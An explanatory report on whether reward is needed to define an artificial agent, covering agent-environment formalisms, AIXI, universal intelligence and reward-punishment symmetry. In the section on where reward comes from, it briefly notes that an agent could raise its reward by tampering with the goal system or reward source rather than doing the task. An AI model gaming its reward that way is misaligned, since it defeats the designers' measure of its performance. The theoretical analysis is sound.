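# Is Reward Needed to Define an Artificial Agent?

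## Agents, environments and interaction histories

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Chess programs, laundry-folding robots and chatbots are all examples. To prove general results about agents, theorists use a simplified model in which the agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, the environment returns an observation, and the cycle repeats. The environment is everything outside the agent, so a chess program's environment includes the opponent as well as the board.

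In many theories, the environment's response to each action includes a number called the reward, and the agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which systems learn by trial and error, developed around this idea, and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, receives a reward at every step. Other theories omit the reward or replace it with a different measure of success. Whether something needs a reward to be an agent therefore depends partly on how "agent" is defined.

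### The exchange

The formal setup begins with a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) requires at least two actions, since an agent with only one would have nothing to choose, and at least one observation. An interaction history, or history, is the full sequence of actions and observations exchanged so far. It can be empty, if nothing has happened yet. If the actions are L and R and the observations are 0 and 1, then L1 is a history of one step and L1 L0 is a history of two. In this example, there are four histories of one step, sixteen of two steps, and more than a trillion of twenty.

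An environment is a function that gives, for every history and latest action, a probability distribution over the next observation. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which the environment is a row of biased coins, the action picks a coin to toss, and the observation is heads or tails. Earlier tosses don't affect the result. In the paper's other example, a text conversation about changing a light bulb, the reply to a message depends on everything both sides have already written. The definition also covers the Markov decision process, the textbook model in which the agent sees the environment's current state and only that state and the latest action affect what comes next.

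An agent is a function that gives, for every history, a probability distribution over the next action. Here λ(a | h) is the probability that agent λ takes action a after history h, and e(o | h, a) is the probability that environment e then produces observation o. A deterministic agent is the special case that puts probability 1 on a single action after each history, which is how the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduces the term.

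Nobody could write out such a function in full, because the table would need a trillion rows for the twentieth step alone. The function describes behaviour completely but does not specify what kind of mechanism produces it.

### Definitions without a reward

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave an early version. Their "agent function" maps the sequence of percepts so far to an action, where a percept is what the agent receives in one time step. The function doesn't need past actions as an input because it is deterministic, so they can be worked out from the function and the percepts. Their environment has an inner state. One function gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and another, the perceptual filter, determines how much of the state the agent sees.

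Russell and Subramanian define success only after they have defined agents and environments. They introduce a utility function that assigns a number to the whole history of environment states and that "should be seen as external to the agent and its environment". The value of an agent is the utility of the state history it produces, or an average of such utilities if the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face. Their running example is a mail-sorting machine that scans an address and routes the letter to a bin. Its score depends on how accurately it sorts, how many pieces it rejects and whether it jams. The definition does not require the environment to report that score to the machine. They add that some designs may contain an explicit copy of the utility function, but a design can work well without one.

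They also distinguish the agent function from the program that implements it. In tournament chess on an ordinary personal computer, some agent function scores the most expected points against a given set of opponents, but they maintain that no program on that machine can play this way because it would run out of time. They wanted to find the best program for a given machine, but their starting point is more useful for the question of reward: "what counts in the first instance is what it does". A definition of that kind puts no condition on the agent's internals, so it cannot require the agent to contain something that tracks reward.

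Abel and colleagues (2023) build on these agent functions and generalize them, using probabilities instead of fixed choices and including past actions in the history. They introduce a reward function only after defining agents and environments. It maps an action and an observation to a number, and they take no position on whether the agent computes that number itself or finds it in the observation. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same definitions to measure how much an agent and its environment influence each other, without using reward. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) also uses this pair of definitions, then defines the reward function separately and makes no assumption about where the reward comes from.

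These researchers still accept reward as a way to specify an agent's purpose, which they treat as separate from defining an agent. The 2023 paper and *Darwin Mobile Agent* both assume that a reward function can capture all the relevant goals. The definition of an agent is not settled, however. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. They count agents that learn to maximise a reward signal as an important special case.

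### The probability of a history

Put an agent and an environment together and they generate histories at random, some more often than others. Suppose the question is how likely the history L1 L0 is. Follow the events in order:

- Before anything has happened, the agent takes action L with probability 0.8.
- After L, the environment answers with observation 1 with probability 0.7.
- After L1, the agent takes L again with probability 0.9.
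- After L1 L, the environment answers with 0 with probability 0.3.

The probability of the whole history is the product of the four numbers, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.1512. Multiplication works in any order, so the agent's numbers can go in one group and the environment's in another:

(0.8 × 0.9) × (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.72 × 0.21 = 0.1512

The same regrouping works for a history of any length. For two steps it reads, in symbols,

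P(a₁o₁a₂o₂) = [λ(a₁) × λ(a₂ | a₁o₁)] × [e(o₁ | a₁) × e(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂)]

and each further step adds one term to each bracket. So the probability of a history is the agent's factor times the environment's factor. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, state this as a lemma in a setting where every percept includes a reward. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, write out the same split with actions and observations alone, and define reward functions only afterwards, on complete histories.

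The 0.72 is the probability that the agent supplies the actions in this history, assuming that the environment supplies the observations. The 0.21 is the probability that the environment supplies the observations, assuming that the agent supplies the actions. Neither factor is the probability of the history itself. The environment's factors for all sixteen two-step histories add up to 4 instead of 1, because they add up to 1 for each of the four possible pairs of actions. How often L1 L0 will happen therefore can't be calculated from the environment alone, without an agent's action probabilities. The split also requires the agent to commit to its action before it sees the observation that follows, an ordering that *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) makes explicit.

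The split makes environments easy to compare. A second environment that answers at random, giving each observation probability 0.5, has a factor of 0.25 for L1 L0, against 0.21 for the original. Someone trying to infer which environment produced this history need only compare these two factors, because the agent's factor of 0.72 cancels out.

The formalism does not require a reward, and no step of the calculation used one. The observations 1 and 0 were labels that could equally have stood for a light going on and off, or for a point scored and a point missed, without changing the arithmetic. Murjani and Patel point out that, in their framework, a reward with finitely many possible values can be included in the observation by treating each pair of observation and reward as one larger observation.

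### Histories that never happen

By definition, an agent has an action distribution for every history. This seems wasteful, because an agent that always opens with L never reaches a history that opens with R.

An agent must have entries for histories that may never occur partly because its definition mentions no environment. A history that begins L0 may be impossible in one environment and routine in another, so the agent needs an entry for it. But this does not explain the entries for histories that begin with R, which the agent will not produce in any environment. Alexander and colleagues, following earlier work by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, require these entries anyway because doing so, they say, "simplifies many definitions".

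This convention complicates a construction by Alexander and colleagues, who blend several agents into one that behaves as if one of them had been drawn at random at the start and left to play throughout. After each history, the blend weights each agent by how well that agent's factor fits the actions so far. For example, an equal blend of an agent that always plays L and one that always plays R opens with either action at even odds, and after an L it plays L forever. Neither agent could have produced a history in which the actions were L and then R, so both factors are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The definition still requires action probabilities after that history, so Alexander and colleagues add a separate clause that gives every action equal probability.

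A better reason for the convention than tidiness is that theorists often want to know how well an agent would perform from some point onwards. Abel and colleagues (2023) define an agent's performance after any history, including one that a different agent began and this one takes over partway through. Without an entry for that inherited history, the agent's performance from then on would be undefined.

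The same holds for the environment, where the missing entries can matter a great deal. Murjani and Patel describe two candidate models of a simple maze with two actions, wait and run. Under both models, waiting produces "left" or "right" at random. Running repeats the first observation under one model and produces another coin flip under the other. If an agent always waits, both models give its observations the same probabilities, so a Bayesian observer who starts with even odds between them still has even odds after a million steps. Murjani and Patel proved this and checked the proof by computer. Running even once would help. If the first observation was "left" and running then shows "right", the model that repeats the first observation is ruled out, because it gives that history a probability of zero.

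One can drop the unused entries and describe only what a given pair can produce. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an environment with one hidden bit. One action resets the bit to a fair coin flip, the other holds it still, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. Since an agent might hold the bit for any length of time and gather more and more evidence, a full model of this environment needs infinitely many states. If the environment is coupled to a controller that never holds more than twice before resetting, six states are enough, including a sink that absorbs every action the controller would not take. But this smaller model describes the environment only under this controller. If another controller holds three times in a row, the model moves to the sink.

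### Swapping the two sides

The definitions of agent and environment are similar, since each is a function from the history so far to a distribution over the next symbol. Abel and colleagues make the resemblance exact in their 2025 paper. They allow either side to move first, let the agent respond to histories that end in an observation, and let the environment respond to histories that end in an action. Swapping the set of actions with the set of observations then turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. This works because the 2025 paper requires at least two observations as well as at least two actions. The 2023 definition permits a single observation, so some swaps would leave an agent with only one possible action.

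The paper illustrates this with a poker game between two players, Alice and Bob. Each player's actions are the other's observations, so each is the other's environment. The influence of Alice's play on Bob is a single quantity, which the paper calls Alice's empowerment from her perspective and Bob's plasticity from his. The more chips Alice holds, the more bets she can make and the more her play can influence his.

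So nothing in the bare formalism marks one side as having goals. Calling one function "the agent" is a choice of viewpoint, and some critics think this definition counts too many things as agents. A reward signal would break the symmetry, because only one side would receive a number to maximise.

### The word "policy"

These papers differ in their vocabulary. Alexander and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing an agent with a policy, which they define as a map from a single observation to a distribution over actions. An agent that plays R whenever the latest observation is 0 has a policy in this narrow sense. An agent that switches to R once it has seen 0 twice does not, because its action also depends on earlier observations.

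Most of the other authors let a policy depend on the whole history, which, according to Abel and colleagues in 2023, leaves "no real distinction between an agent and a policy". Lu and colleagues draw a different distinction, in which the policy is the rule that generates the actions and the agent is the thing that executes it, which may be a neural network with a training algorithm and a store of past data. The two look the same from the environment's side. This report uses both "agent" and "history-based policy" to mean the function from histories to action distributions. The meaning of "percept" also varies. Alexander and colleagues and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* use it for an observation and a reward together, while Russell and Subramanian's percepts have no reward component.

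### Where a reward could go

So far, the formalism has an agent, an environment and a history, but no reward. There are four ways to add one: as part of the agent's input, as a score that an outside observer keeps, as part of the agent's training process, or as the agent's own utility function.

When reward is part of the input, every percept includes a number, and the agent's next action may depend on the numbers so far. *Reward as Observation* (2026) describes an extreme case, a policy that sees only its most recent rewards and actions and none of the ordinary observations. Such a policy can be moved unchanged between two robots with entirely different sensors, provided that they share the same actions and rewards, but it needs rewards frequent enough to guide its actions.

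Russell and Subramanian's utility function amounts to an outside score that whoever designs or chooses agents can use to rank them. It can depend on facts that never reach the agent, because it is computed from the environment's states and the agent receives only what the perceptual filter lets through.

Reward can shape an agent's function during training and then be removed. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give the example of robots that learn to fold clothes or open doors in a laboratory, where thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors supply the reward. Once training stops and their behaviour is fixed, the robots can work in an unchanging environment without that equipment. Vamplew and Foale's main point, however, is that some agents with multiple objectives still need reward as an input after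 all learning has ended. Suppose an agent has two objectives and its score is the lower of the two totals. The first step gives 4 points to one objective at random, and at the second step the agent chooses which objective receives 4 more. If the agent can observe the first reward, it can balance the totals and score 4 every time; otherwise it chooses the wrong objective half the time and averages 2.

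Finally, reward can be located inside the agent. Lu and colleagues treat reward as a function of the history that expresses the agent's own preferences, whereas in the usual picture the environment sends a designated signal. The function may simply read a number out of the latest observation, so reward can be in both the agent's input and its preferences. An agent's own utility function can have the same mathematical form as an outside score, since both may assign a number to a whole history. The difference is whether the agent uses it. The mail sorter would put the letters into the same bins without the outside score, but an agent that picks each action by calculating expected utility could not choose without its utility function.

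## How reward became part of the definition

In universal theories of intelligence, putting a reward in every percept goes back to the first account of AIXI, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). Hutter wanted to define the best possible agent for a designer who knows neither the environment the agent will face nor the goal it should pursue. He began with a reward-free exchange of actions and inputs and noted the "nice symmetry" between the two sides. He then split each input into a regular part and a number, which he called the credit and later renamed the reward. The agent's task is to maximize the sum of these numbers.

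Hutter broke the symmetry between agent and environment for a practical reason. He expected humans to end up as the agent's environment, and humans would want to tell the agent what is good and bad, "not the other way round". The environment can also treat part of the agent's output as a reward, but the setup doesn't require it to learn from that reward.

Hutter and Shane Legg later turned this framework into a definition of machine intelligence, which they first sketched in 2005. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) gave a short version, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gave the full one, including their reasons for using a reward.

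### The case for a reward

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition, distilled from psychologists' writings, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Testing this ability requires a goal. They allow that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without an objective, but nobody could observe its intelligence, and it would have no practical consequences.

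The agent also has to find out what the goal is. Its designer could build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one. Someone could explain the goal in words, but this assumes that the agent understands language, and even dogs and cats understand little of it. Animal trainers use treats instead, and Legg and Hutter do much the same. They add a channel "with the simplest possible semantics", which carries a number indicating how good the agent's current situation is. The agent's goal is now fixed in the narrow sense that it always tries to get more reward, but in a broader sense the goal can be almost anything, because the environment can give rewards for winning a game, solving a puzzle or doing a trick.

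This is a good argument about how to test intelligence in general. Chatbots can now take a goal in plain language, but a test for all possible agents can't assume that every agent can. The argument is weaker when applied to what an agent is, because it assumes that goals vary and that the agent doesn't know its goal beforehand. Neither is true of Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting machine, whose designer settled the goal before building it.

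Legg and Hutter's formal definition doesn't require an agent to respond to reward. Their agent is the same kind of function as in the reward-free version, except that the histories also contain rewards. Their examples include a human pushing buttons on a keyboard and an algorithm that outputs the digits of √e. The algorithm's output doesn't depend on anything it receives, including rewards, but it still counts as an agent.

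### Value

One of their examples is the Two Coins Game. In each round, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The observation is the actual number of heads, and the reward is $1 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. The best strategy is therefore to always guess 1, which earns an average of 50 cents a round.

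The value of an agent in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. With π for the agent, μ for the environment and r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards,

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

where E is the average over all the histories that π and μ can produce together, weighted by their probabilities.

The sum of rewards over an endless interaction may be infinite, and stopping the count early can favour an agent that earns less in the long run. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 per step, and earns 1.0 per step from then on. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 steps but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000.

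The usual remedy is to discount later rewards. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten steps away counts as about 0.42. But the choice of 0.95 is arbitrary, and an agent that discounts at this rate plans only about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The Two Coins Game would qualify if its prizes shrank fast enough, for example to 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third. The rate at which the environment's rewards shrink then determines how much early success matters, so no separate discount is needed.

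### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter measure general ability by combining an agent's values in all environments that meet this condition and have probabilities a computer program can calculate. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have equal weight. They give more weight to simpler environments.

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a typical random string of the same length needs a program about as long as itself. For an environment μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes how μ responds to actions. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit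 description gives about one in a million.

The universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ, is the weighted sum of its values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58. An agent that assumes the simpler rule will do better on average under this measure, but not every time. In another example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Every "yes" wins the note until the thirteenth, when a "yes" gets the player shot. A sensible player who has learned the pattern dies, while one who hasn't noticed it may survive. This environment counts towards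 the total too, but its exception at round thirteen takes extra bits to describe, so it should weigh less than the version in which "yes" always wins the note.

Under this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations would score higher. Since the environment produces the rewards, the sum covers different goals as well as different surroundings. A game of chess that rewards the agent for losing is a different environment from one that rewards it for winning.

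Legg and Hutter acknowledge two well-known weaknesses in the measure. No program can compute K, so one can only approximate Υ. K also depends on the choice of universal computer, which is roughly the choice of programming language. Changing the computer alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents.

### AIXI's rule

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, states the rule by which it picks its action at step k, looking ahead to a final step m. With a for actions, o for observations and r for rewards, the rule is

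aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The parentheses after each operation show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- **Σ(q)** runs over programs q that might be the environment. A program qualifies only if, given the agent's actions, it outputs all the percepts received so far, followed by the particular future percepts under consideration.
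- **2^(−ℓ(q))** is the weight of a program of length ℓ(q) bits. Added together, these weights form the universal prior, which favours futures that short programs predict. Hutter calls it a semimeasure because its total can fall below one: some programs stop producing output.
- **rₖ + … + rₘ** is the total reward in that future, from the current step to the last.
- **Σ and max** alternate because the agent and the environment take turns. Each Σ averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each max picks the best action in light of the percepts before it.
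- **arg max** returns the best action for the current step. AIXI takes that action, receives a real percept and does the whole calculation again.

Suppose, for example, that only two programs fit the history so far and that they always give the same observations. Under the first, which is 10 bits long, action L gives a reward of 1 and action R gives 0. Under the second, which is 12 bits long, the rewards are reversed. The weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the first program has 80% of the total. With one step left, AIXI plays L, for an expected reward of 0.8. With two steps left, it plays L first, then repeats L if the reward was 1 or switches to R if it was 0. Its expected total is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, compared with 1.2 if it started with R.

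Legg and Hutter show that an agent's universal intelligence equals its value in a single environment that blends all the others according to their weights. AIXI is defined as the agent that does best in this blend, so its top score on the scale isn't independent evidence that the scale measures intelligence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* (2018) compares AIXI to an ideal scientist who starts with every possible hypothesis about the world and discards those that the data contradict. It also stresses that AIXI is "far from being a blueprint", because no computer can run it.

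### Informing and scoring

Rewards enter AIXI's rule in two places. Past rewards are part of the history, so they help determine which programs remain candidates and give the agent evidence about which actions lead to reward. Future rewards make up the total that AIXI tries to maximise, which is also the measure of its performance.

Combining the jobs makes poor performance hard to interpret, which Legg and Hutter illustrate with animal experiments. A researcher can't explain a task to an animal and has to guide it with food instead. If the animal does badly, it may be unable to solve the task, or it may not have worked out what the task is. Their own measure has the same ambiguity, which they accept for the sake of generality.

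Scoring doesn't require the agent to see the reward. An examiner could run the Two Coins Game, show the agent only the number of heads and record its winnings privately. The formula for value would still apply, because it averages total reward over histories whether or not the agent sees it. The only difference is that the agent's action probabilities could no longer depend on the rewards. One could define universal intelligence with hidden rewards in the same way. Russell and Subramanian's utility function is already a score of this kind.

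If the score is hidden, however, an agent can't learn which goal it has. Suppose the examiner flips a coin beforehand to choose between the ordinary game and a reversed one, which pays $1 for every wrong guess. The two coins behave the same way in both games. An agent that sees its winnings can tell after one round which game it is in. It can then average 50 cents a round in the ordinary game by guessing 1 and 75 cents in the reversed game by guessing 0, or 62.5 cents across the two. An agent that sees only the coins averages exactly 50 cents whatever it does, because each guess wins in one game and loses in the other. If the coins are biased, the agent can learn this and predict them better, but however many rounds it plays, it can't learn whether it should be trying to guess right or wrong.

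The same reasoning applies to any two environments that give identical observations but different rewards. An agent with a hidden score receives the same percepts with the same probabilities in both, so no action can give it evidence for one over the other. An agent that always waited in Murjani and Patel's maze had a similar problem, but it could have solved it by running.

An agent that can't see rewards can still rely on its initial assumptions. In the example of the two programs, an AIXI-like agent without access to rewards would favour the shorter program and play L twice, for an expected total of 1.6. The total would be 1.8 if it could see the first reward and correct a wrong first move. If the weighting treats each goal and its opposite equally, the initial assumptions no longer help, which is why agents that ignore reward score zero in some versions of universal intelligence that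 include negative rewards.

How much an agent loses without a reward signal depends on what its designer has built in and what its observations reveal. A program designed to seek checkmate can see from the board whether it has won, so it doesn't need a reward signal. Legg and Hutter's playground slide is at the other extreme. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward at each step and climbing gives none, but sliding down afterwards gives sixteen times the reward that resting would have given at that step. The observation is always blank, so if the reward were hidden too, the agent would receive no information and could never discover that the climb is worthwhile.

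### Where the reward comes from

In the formal framework, the environment produces the agent's reward, but Legg and Hutter concede that, strictly speaking, reward is "an interpretation of the state of the environment". They were replying to critics who find it unrealistic to suppose that the universe would keep an agent's total reward below 1. They answer that the universe itself does not assign rewards to particular agents. In humans, the interpretation is internal. Someone who touches a hot object feels pain, but the pain is not a property of the object. Perhaps, then, reward should be part of the agent.

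They decline to take that step because, if the agent had complete control over its rewards, the perfect agent could always give itself the maximum, whatever was happening around it. Its score would then not measure its ability to achieve anything else. They suggest that the human equivalent might be taking drugs. They think a more accurate framework would have an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, but for simplicity they include the goal system in the environment.

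Their argument shows that the agent shouldn't control the reward, but not that the reward must come from outside. Pain arises inside the body, yet people can't turn it off at will. A robot could likewise carry its own goal system, as long as the part that chooses actions couldn't set the reward directly. Moving the goal system outside also doesn't guarantee that the agent can't interfere with it, because the agent's actions affect its environment. AIXI's rule counts a reward the same way whether the agent got it by doing the task or by tampering with whatever issues the rewards.

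### The framework in 2026

Theorists still use the reward-based framework, including for agents that work quite differently from AIXI. AIXI is model-based, meaning it chooses actions by predicting how the environment will respond. Many practical reinforcement learning systems are model-free and learn directly which actions tend to bring reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimal performance in this very general setting. The agent, AIQI, estimates how much reward will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes chooses at random to keep exploring. Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually gets within any chosen margin of the best possible value and stays there. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true probabilities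 of its own future rewards.

Kim and Lee keep the percept as a pair of observation and reward, use a discounted form of value, and compare their agent, AIQI, with AIXI. They remove the model of the environment, which makes AIQI depend on reward even more directly than AIXI does. AIQI learns by predicting its return, a discounted total of the rewards over a fixed number of steps, and it calculates the true returns from the rewards in its history. If the return covers three steps, for example, AIQI can't calculate the return for step 10 until it has received the reward at step 12. Kim and Lee handle this delay by inserting returns into the history only at intervals, spaced so that all the necessary rewards have arrived before the next prediction. Without visible rewards, AIQI would have no returns to learn from, whereas an agent like AIXI could still learn to predict its observations.

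In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the framework's intelligence measure as a conceptual scale. Their group is mostly at Google DeepMind and includes Legg and Hutter. They place artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the level of a median human and artificial superintelligence (ASI) above large, well-coordinated groups of human experts, with AIXI as the upper limit. They say their use of the measure is "not literal", and they set no numerical thresholds for either level. They need only the idea of a continuum along which systems can keep improving well past human ability. They also acknowledge the criticism that average performance across all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for systems meant to be useful in this one.

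Genewein and colleagues still use reward both to give the agent "partial information about the task" and to score the agent by its expected total reward. But they describe an environment as a combination of dynamics, which govern how the world changes and what the agent perceives, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each change and action. The reward function is close to the separate goal system that Legg and Hutter had set aside for simplicity, although the agent still receives the resulting number at every step.

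## Representing an agent that makes no use of reward

One can translate an agent from a theory without rewards into a theory with rewards, or the other way round, without changing what the agent does. A problem arises when someone scores the translated agent by the rewards it collects.

### Deleting the rewards

Take a reward-free agent λ, such as the imitating agents in Ortega (2026), *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, whose histories contain only actions and observations. In a framework with rewards, λ has no entry for any history beyond the empty one, because every percept carries an extra number. The remedy is to delete the numbers before the agent acts. If h⁻ is the history h without its rewards, the translated agent π is

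π(a | h) = λ(a | h⁻)

Suppose each percept in the example with actions L and R and observations 0 and 1 also carries a reward of −0.5, 0 or 0.5. There are then twelve one-step histories instead of four. The translated agent behaves the same way after L1 whichever reward came with the 1, so λ's entry for L1 appears three times in π's table. Each of λ's entries for a two-step history appears nine times.

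The resulting agent π is reward-ignoring, meaning that its action probabilities do not depend on the rewards in the history. Every reward-ignoring agent is the translation of exactly one reward-free agent, so the translation loses no information about λ's behaviour. It also preserves the probabilities of actions and observations, even when an environment's observations depend on earlier rewards. Summing the environment's factors over every possible assignment of rewards gives an ordinary reward-free environment, in which λ produces the same actions and observations, with the same probabilities, as π does in the original.

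The translation does not carry over a standard of success. In a reward framework, the score of Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter is whatever reward the environment gives, and this matches the designer's standard only if somebody writes the environment to reward the sorter by that standard.

### Counting the reward as part of the observation

Murjani and Patel suggest translating in the other direction by treating each pair of observation and reward as a single larger observation. For example, two observations and three rewards make six pairs. The agent's table keeps the same entries under new names, so an agent that learned from rewards still does. AIXI takes the same actions after this translation. The new set of observations is finite only if the set of rewards is finite.

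Treating each pair as a single symbol loses the information that part of it was a reward. A list of six symbols doesn't show that the pair (1, 0.5) is better than the pair (1, −0.5). The formula for value has nothing to add up, so it can no longer be used to distinguish an agent that does well from one that does badly. Recovering value requires a separate function that maps each symbol to a number. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, set up their frameworks this way from the start because it simplifies some technical details. Another option is to use a different criterion, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists several proposals for utility functions in AIXI-like agents.

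The two translations don't undo each other. If we take an agent that learns from rewards, put its rewards into its observations, and then translate it back into a reward framework with the deletion rule, each percept contains a new reward. The agent ignores this new reward but still responds to the old one inside the observation. By the definition above it is now a reward-ignoring agent, although its behaviour depends on the same numbers as before.

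### Dual agents and dual environments

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) worked out how agents that ignore reward score on a version of universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's weighted sum of an agent's values over computable environments. Rewards in the original version ranged from 0 to 1. Alexander and Hutter also allowed punishments, so rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and −r was a possible reward whenever r was. With negative rewards, an agent's total can oscillate forever without converging, as in an environment that alternates between rewards of +1 and −1. They therefore admitted only computable environments in which every agent has a well-defined expected total reward between −1 and 1.

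Their proof works by swapping rewards and punishments. Let s̄ be the history s with the sign of every reward reversed. The dual of an agent π, written π̄, responds to each history as π would respond to the reversed one:

π̄(a | s) = π(a | s̄)

If π repeats actions that brought rewards, π̄ repeats actions that brought punishments. The dual of an environment μ reverses signs twice, once in the history it receives and once in the reward it sends:

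μ̄(o, r | s) = μ(o, −r | s̄)

Here s includes the agent's latest action. The observations are unchanged, so a dual chess environment shows the same board as the original but gives negative reward where the original gives positive reward.

Now let the two duals interact. Alexander and Hutter prove, one symbol at a time, that π̄ and μ̄ produce the reversed history s̄ exactly as often as π and μ produce s. The first percept is equally likely apart from the sign of its reward. The dual agent then reverses the sign back and acts as π would have acted, the dual environment does likewise, and so on. Every history keeps its probability while its total changes sign, so

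V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ)

Taking the dual twice restores the original. Putting π̄ in place of π therefore gives

V(π, μ̄) = −V(π̄, μ)

An agent that ignores reward is its own dual, because reversing the signs of the rewards doesn't change its behavior. The second identity therefore becomes V(π, μ̄) = −V(π, μ), meaning that the agent's value in the dual environment is the negative of its value in the original.

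### Equal weights

These gains and losses cancel in the final score only if an environment and its dual have the same weight. Weights depend on program length, and on an ordinary universal machine the shortest programs for μ and μ̄ may differ in length.

Alexander and Hutter show how to alter a machine to remove the difference. Every program for the altered machine begins with a one-bit keyword, POS or NEG. After POS, the rest of the program runs as it did on the old machine. After NEG, the machine reverses the signs of the rewards in the incoming history, runs the rest of the program, and reverses the sign of the reward that comes out. Swapping the keyword turns any program for μ into a program of the same length for μ̄, so the two environments have equal complexity. The construction works for any universal machine that can separate the program from the history in its input.

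They argue that the change removes a bias. Treating positive numbers as good and negative numbers as bad is only a convention, and a theory with the opposite convention would be just as valid. A program that defines an environment should therefore specify which convention it uses.

With equal weights, one can pair each environment with its dual in the sum. The result is

Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π)

for every agent. If π ignores rewards, then π̄ = π, so Υ(π) = −Υ(π), and the only number equal to its own negative is 0. Alexander and Hutter give the example of an agent that repeats one action for ever. Any total it earns in one environment by "blind luck" it pays back in the dual.

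### A two-round example

Suppose there are just two environments, with equal weight, and each lasts two rounds. Action a always gives a reward of +0.5 in the first environment and −0.5 in the second, which is the first's dual. Action b always gives a reward of 0 in both, and the observations are uninformative.

| Agent | Total where a pays +0.5 | Total where a pays −0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
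| Always a | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, then a again only after +0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| a, then a again only after −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |

The third agent has no advantage in the first round, because it must try action a before it can know which environment it is in. It gains in the second round by switching to b after a loss. The fourth agent is its dual and gets the opposite average.

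An agent can read its rewards and still score 0. One that repeats action a after any nonzero reward, positive or negative, also totals +1 and −1. Alexander and colleagues call an agent self-dual if reversing the signs of all rewards leaves its behaviour unchanged. This agent is self-dual, and so is every agent that ignores rewards. They think it reasonable for a measure of intelligence to give reward-ignoring agents 0. They also prove that a measure of this kind gives every self-dual agent 0 exactly when it gives opposite scores to every agent and its dual, the agent that behaves as the original would if all reward signs were reversed. A measure that gives all self-dual agents 0 must therefore give negative scores to agents that seek punishment.

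Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had already used the sign trick in a practical test. They generated random programs in BF, a tiny programming language with eight commands, and ran them as environments. The first bit of each program determined whether its rewards were negated. An agent that acted at random scored 0, as they expected. In runs of 100,000 steps, all the learning agents scored higher, including the simplest, Freq, which tracks the average reward for each action and ignores observations. An agent that uses only observations has an expected score of exactly 0 on this test.

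### An agent that follows instructions

An agent could read instructions in its observations and carry them out perfectly without its actions ever depending on rewards. It might prove theorems, repair engines or book flights on request. By Alexander and Hutter's result, such an agent has a universal intelligence of 0 on a symmetric machine, the same as an agent that always presses one button.

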